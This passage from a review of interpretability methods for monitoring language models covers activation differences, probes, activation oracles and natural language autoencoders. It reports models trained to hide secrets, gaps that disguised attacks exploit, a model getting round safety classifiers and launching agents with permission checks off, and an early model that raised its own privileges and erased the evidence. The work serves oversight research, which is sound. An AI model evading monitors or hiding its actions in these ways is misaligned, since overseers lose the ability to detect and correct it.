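A different method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and calculated the average difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

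δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. Minder and colleagues inserted δ into the model and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. For most groups of models, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations also made the model write text like its fine-tuning data. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for a joke.

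The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, including some with false beliefs and some trained on dangerous medical or financial advice. An AI investigator with these results and five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. With the results, it got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

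A constant shift such as δ can show what someone trained the model to do, which complicates the idea that constant activity is harmless bookkeeping. Like the nearly constant neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, the shift is useless for telling one conversation from another. To find it, an auditor needs a version of the model from before the training.

### How well purpose-built models represent ordinary ones

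The traces are clear partly because the training was so narrow. If every example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making baking more likely in all its predictions. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the activation along δ with its value from the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data but improved predictions of ordinary text in two of three models, so the shift was a form of overfitting.

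Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace. One ordinary example for every ten narrow ones weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the investigator no longer reliably identified the subject. The models, especially Llama, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

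Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an earlier version of their study, they trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated chats, and internal methods were unrealistically effective on the model that kept a secret word. The final version used ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones.

Success on purpose-built models probably overstates how well auditors would do with a bad tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training, since such a tendency might be spread more thinly through the network. But purpose-built models can also make auditing look too hard, because their makers often train them not to confess. They are most useful for comparing methods under known conditions, and much less useful for estimating how often monitors would miss harm in ordinary models.

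### Reasons for concern

One argument starts from multiple realisation, the idea that different arrangements can do the same job, as a pendulum or a quartz crystal can keep time. If a network can produce the same harmful behaviour in many ways, describing one of them does little to rule out the others. There is good evidence that networks can do this. Eswar and colleagues increased refusal by deleting either of two sets of weights that barely overlapped, and Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each switch the same answer. The lies that Moustafa and colleagues studied didn't share one reliable direction.

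But this argument applies to described components too. Two features with good labels can support the same behaviour, and an alternative route doesn't have to pass through the undescribed part. Multiple realisation also has limits in practice. In Google DeepMind's test, one direction was enough to detect almost all the harmful requests, even though they came with very different jailbreaks. The argument is a strong reason to test monitors on several forms of the same behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about where in the network the unfamiliar forms will be.

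A second concern is that a general-purpose slot could hold a harmful plan, since context-binding latents seem to mark whatever topic a text is about. The closest experiment used another model that Cywiński and colleagues trained, which followed a coded instruction in each prompt without revealing it. The instruction could be almost anything, such as replying in Polish or using three sentences, so no label could describe it in advance. Internal readings still improved the auditor's guesses, which suggests that the model represented the instruction in familiar terms while following it. But these instructions were short and harmless, and a long-term plan might look different.

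Bookkeeping could also affect safety without holding harmful content, by changing whether the model responds safely. Suppose the score for starting a refusal is 4 points higher than that for starting to comply. If those are the only options and the system samples at random, the model complies 1.8% of the time. If a confidence neuron halves every score, the difference falls to 2 points and the model complies 11.9% of the time, even though a refusal feature in an earlier layer would be as active as before.

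This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments on confidence neurons didn't test refusals. The mechanism would make no difference in a system that always picks the top token. A monitor for harmful requests could still raise an alarm, since the request would be unchanged. The mechanism would be a bigger problem for a monitor that treats an active refusal feature as proof that the model will refuse.

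### Reasons for reassurance

The main argument against danger hidden outside the described features is that a harmful plan needs ordinary concepts. To sabotage a program, a model has to represent the program, the flaw it is introducing and probably the person who might notice, and most of these concepts are useful for other tasks. The nearly perfect detection of harmful requests and the features about AI regulation both support this argument. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also cites work in which probes detected deceptive intent.

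Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that probing assumes a misaligned model forms coherent, detectable representations of its goals, and that researchers disagree about this. Their results are encouraging. They trained probes for dishonesty with only one to ten dishonest answers, and adding hundreds of honest answers raised the best probes' AUROC by an average of 0.055. But a probe can detect a concept that has no label, as the game of secret leaders seems to show. The parts of a plan can also be harmless individually; for example, a feature for a colleague's name and another for a configuration file shouldn't set off an alarm.

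Another reassuring argument is that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for hiding anything in the part an SAE leaves undescribed. Training changes the weights according to the text the model produces, and researchers usually fit the SAE afterwards. Which part is left undescribed also depends on the SAE they fit. Deliberate concealment from an SAE is therefore unlikely unless developers train the model against the monitor.

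For the AuditBench models given the more robust version of training not to confess, internal tools reduced the investigator's success by about 4 percentage points on average. This isn't good evidence that the training moved the secret into a less readable form, because many of the conversational tools also stopped helping, at least on the hardest models. The extra information from the tools may just have distracted the investigator.

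Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for being readable. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also tend to capture whatever is common in their training text, so signs of rare harmful behaviour could fall outside the described features even if the model conceals nothing. Training SAEs on more relevant text should therefore help. It did in Google DeepMind's test, but further training on chats removed only about a fifth of the drop in performance on unfamiliar prompts.

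## Monitoring components without describing them

A monitor can read components that nobody has labelled. It can compare whole activations with past examples of harm, flag activations that look unusual, or pass them to a second language model that puts them into words.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The whole activation at each token | A score | Examples of the harm, for training |
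| Error-size alarm | An activation and the SAE's copy of it | A score | Running an SAE on every token |
| Before-and-after comparison | Activations from two versions of a model on the same text | The average shift | Keeping the earlier version |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question about them | An answer in words | Querying a second language model |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description in words | Generating hundreds of tokens per activation |
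| Turn-averaged SAE | The average activation over one message | A short list of latents | Labelling the latents |

### Probes on whole activations

Probes have the best record so far. Google DeepMind trained several on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the simplest probe, which averaged a linear score over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks buried in very long stretches of harmless code.

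Averaging explains the difference. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. One probe that used the highest score raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts. For further tests, Google DeepMind chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result.

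| Prompts | Averaged linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
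| Attacks built up over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language model that reads the prompt, because Gemini has already computed the activations. It also worked on long prompts after training only on short ones. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

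The windowed probe still missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Flash, which read only the text, missed half as many. So access to the whole activation doesn't protect a probe against disguises unlike its training examples.

### Alarms on the size of the reconstruction error

An alarm on reconstruction error needs no examples of harm. It checks only how badly an SAE rebuilds each activation:

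raise an alarm if ‖h − ĥ‖² > T

An SAE trained on ordinary text should reconstruct familiar activations fairly well, so a large reconstruction error might mean that the model is doing something unfamiliar. There seem to be no published measurements of how well an alarm based on this error detects harmful behaviour, and existing research on the error isn't encouraging.

One problem is that the size of the error doesn't indicate its direction. In the earlier example with two neurons, the error was (0, 1) during deception and (0, −1) during honesty. Its squared size was 1 in both cases, so an alarm based on error size could not distinguish deception from honesty.

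The alarm would probably also go off again and again on the harmless contexts that Engels and colleagues found difficult for small and large SAEs alike. It would add little to a linear probe, because a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates already predicts most of the variation in the error's size. Subtracting the predictable part might leave something more useful:

surprise = ‖h − ĥ‖² − (v · h + r)

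Here v and r are the weights and constant that best predict the squared error on ordinary text. Someone would still have to test whether the part of the error they don't predict is related to harm.

### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

The average shift that Minder and colleagues measured covers every component in a layer, including those whose activity is constant, but somebody has to interpret it. Their method adds the shift to the model's activations at a strength tuned over roughly 100 trial runs.

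Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used a simpler method. They gave the shift to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, and always asked it to describe what was happening in the text. They tested this on six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or risky advice about extreme sports. Ordinary chats made up half of the training data. An AI investigator that used the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with the tuned method. A score of 2 means that the investigator identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but not that anything was wrong with the model.

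*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a newer kind of describing model to the same problem. Whichever tool is used to interpret it, the comparison is better suited to an audit before release than to live monitoring, because the shift can't be used to distinguish one conversation from another.

### Activation oracles

To query an oracle, a researcher writes a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the method adds one activation v from the monitored model to the oracle's own activation a at each placeholder:

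a′ = a + ‖a‖ · v / ‖v‖

This keeps the direction of v but discards its length. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes/no questions about a text, and most were requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

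Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. For coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. But Karvonen and colleagues caution that oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

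Oracles can also answer correctly without detecting anything beyond the text. Their training makes them good at recovering the words near an activation, and they can answer many questions by paraphrasing those words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests in which this shortcut doesn't work, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

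The related post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which the monitored model worked on puzzles that were either complete or missing a key fact. The researchers chose 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear with either version, and asked the oracle about the activations behind them. The oracle gave the same verdict on the complete and incomplete versions for 53 of the 54 passages, and it never identified the missing fact.

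In another test, the monitored model changed its answer to please the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle separated these responses from sincere ones with an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so its true advantage over the oracle may be smaller.

In at least one experiment, the oracles did pick up information that wasn't in the text. When researchers pushed a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the push before the model's writing had noticeably changed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* also reports that better training data modestly reduces vague and invented answers.

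A confident "no" from an oracle is weak evidence in monitoring. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, further training can leave an oracle unable to name a particular concept that a linear probe can still find inside the oracle.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need a question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that it consists of two modified copies of the monitored model. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a text, and the second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation:

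h → description → h′

Training rewards the pair for making h′ similar to h. This doesn't involve an SAE's dictionary, so a description can cover what the SAE failed to rebuild. But training encourages the verbalizer to mention something only if that improves the reconstruction. In the two-neuron example, the activation during deception is (4, 1). A description that covers only the first neuron might be reconstructed as (4, 0), which already has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, so mentioning the deception would raise the score by only 0.03.

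The descriptions have been useful in audits. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor without access to the training data uncovered the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, and found them on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark but in less than 1% of real conversations.

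The biggest known problem is invented detail. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. *From Correlation to Cause* cites the original NLA paper's finding that such false claims do not become rarer with training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. A different training objective prevented most of this increase.

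*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how much a description reveals about which claims are true. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to check which of several descriptions led back most closely to the real activation. The right description beat those from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version of itself containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such comparisons, that could easily be chance. So a description can match its activation very well overall and still be unreliable about the one detail a reviewer cares about. A reviewer could check the claims in this test against the conversation, and claims about the model's intentions may well be less reliable.

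Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by having another model reward true statements near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 training steps, but some got worse over the next 400 even as the reconstructions kept improving. Better reconstruction is therefore not a reliable sign of a better monitor. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly reports that rebuilding activations more accurately doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

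The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. If each description takes 300 tokens, describing every token of a 1,000-token response means generating 300,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over a window and describing only the average. Wider windows made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of a response, but easier to notice that a model had invented a fact, until the window became longer than the invented passage. A monitor would therefore need different window lengths for different kinds of harm.

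Oracles and NLAs have done best on models that researchers gave a secret. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on odd behaviour that arose naturally. For example, Gemma misread a short piece of code because the parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". An AI predictor saw the conversation and judged whether an edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. Access to an oracle, an NLA or an SAE didn't improve its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant concept and the behaviour but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The tools might still be useful for detection, since raising an alarm is easier than predicting the effect of an edit, but reviewers probably can't rely on descriptions of a model's activations to learn why it misbehaved.

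### SAEs averaged over a turn

Averaging over a turn, which is one whole message from the user or the model, can also make dictionaries easier to read. In June 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results on SAEs that reconstruct this average activation. If an SAE uses 50 latents for each activation it reconstructs, an ordinary SAE produces 25,000 latent activations for a 500-token message, while a turn-averaged SAE produces 50.

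In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the right answer is 88. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-averaged latents as the better full description of a message 77% of the time. They were less accurate for picking out the right message from a set of ten, at 74% compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's latents.

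This makes properties of a whole message easier to find, but the latents still need labels and the SAE has its own error. Averaging also dilutes any signal that appears at only a few tokens, as it did in the simplest Gemini probe.

### What companies run on live traffic

Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar defence from Anthropic, which combines a linear probe on the model's activations with a small separate language model that classifies the exchange. This combination worked better than a group of separate classifiers that used more compute. Anthropic's researchers set each system to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

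False alarms affect ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's classifiers will still block some harmless requests as a precaution, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Fable 5 handed the conversation to an older model in response to a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

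Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, it found Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer restrictions, working around safety classifiers or starting other agents with permission checks switched off.

Laboratories use NLAs mainly in audits before release. Bazzani and Mossing recount that during one such audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Using hundreds of tokens on an interesting activation is practical in an audit but not in a monitor that reads every request.

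### What an extra alarm costs

Because harmful requests are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

If an error-size alarm that is independent of the first monitor flags 1% of harmless requests and catches two of the five harmful requests that the first monitor missed, it adds about 100,000 false alarms. That is about 50,000 for each extra harmful request caught, compared with about 105 for each one the first monitor caught.

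A second-stage check changes the calculation. Suppose a language model reads the flagged requests, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

| Set-up | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95 | 10,000 |
| Both alarms, no check | 97 | 110,000 |
| First monitor, with a check | 85.5 | 100 |
| Both alarms, with a check on everything | 87.3 | 1,100 |
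| Both alarms, with a check only on what the error-size alarm adds | 96.8 | 11,000 |

With the check, the error-size alarm raises about 555 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught, instead of 50,000. But checking every flagged request also discards 9.5 of the harmful requests that the first monitor caught, far more than the new alarm adds. Checking only the requests that the error-size alarm adds avoids this loss, and the language model then reads only about 1% of all traffic. The check may recognize fewer than 90% of the harmful requests in this group, though, since the language model may miss them for the same reason the first monitor did.

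The service could instead accept 100,000 more false alarms by lowering the first monitor's threshold. If that monitor's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests, accepting 110,000 false alarms in total would raise its catch rate from 95% to about 99.3%. It would then catch four of the five missed requests instead of two. An error-size alarm is therefore worth adding only if it catches a kind of harm that the first monitor can't detect at any reasonable threshold.

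The choice of second stage matters because a second monitor is more likely to catch what the first misses when their errors are more independent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier are more independent than those of two separate classifiers. In Google DeepMind's tests, a probe that passed uncertain prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and did slightly better, though the improvement was within the margin of error.

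### What to cover first

Some researchers want to understand a model's internals thoroughly before relying on them for safety. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* defends this as a slow bet whose benefits nobody can specify in advance, while granting that it may not solve AI safety. The best argument for this position is probably a hypothetical from Barez and colleagues, in which a team misses a deception circuit in the part of the model it hasn't examined.

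The interpretability team at Google DeepMind replies that near-complete understanding isn't necessary. In its view, interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but weak at being complete or precise, so researchers should choose goals that don't depend on completeness. The team wants to judge methods by whether they work on realistic tests. It suggests monitoring first with probes that need little compute, then looking more closely at whatever they flag.

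In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda writes that the team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuild models better, and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. When the team switched to practical tasks, it found that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of but worse than simple methods at detecting a known concept. Nanda also points to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised safety tests. Anthropic made it less likely to do so without having to describe the rest of the model. It took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference from the model's activations.

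The obvious objection is that a method can pass a test for the wrong reason. Activation oracles did well at finding secrets, then fell to about chance when researchers removed the clues in nearby text. Researchers discovered this problem by improving the tests, without a fuller description of the model. That supports the pragmatic position as long as they keep making the tests harder. The result is less reassuring about deception by future models, because nobody has natural examples to test on. Google DeepMind itself acknowledges significant conceptual problems with simple approaches to detecting deception.

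A third option is to start with the components that most affect the output. Arora and colleagues do this when they keep only the highest-scoring neurons for a task, and *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* argues more generally for tying the study of activations to the behaviour they produce. This approach is sensible for explaining a behaviour that researchers have already found. It is weaker for choosing what to monitor, because the components with the largest effect on ordinary text include massive activations, which are nearly the same in every conversation. Researchers could avoid this by ranking components by their effect on the harmful behaviour itself, but they would need examples of that behaviour, and with those they could train a probe instead.
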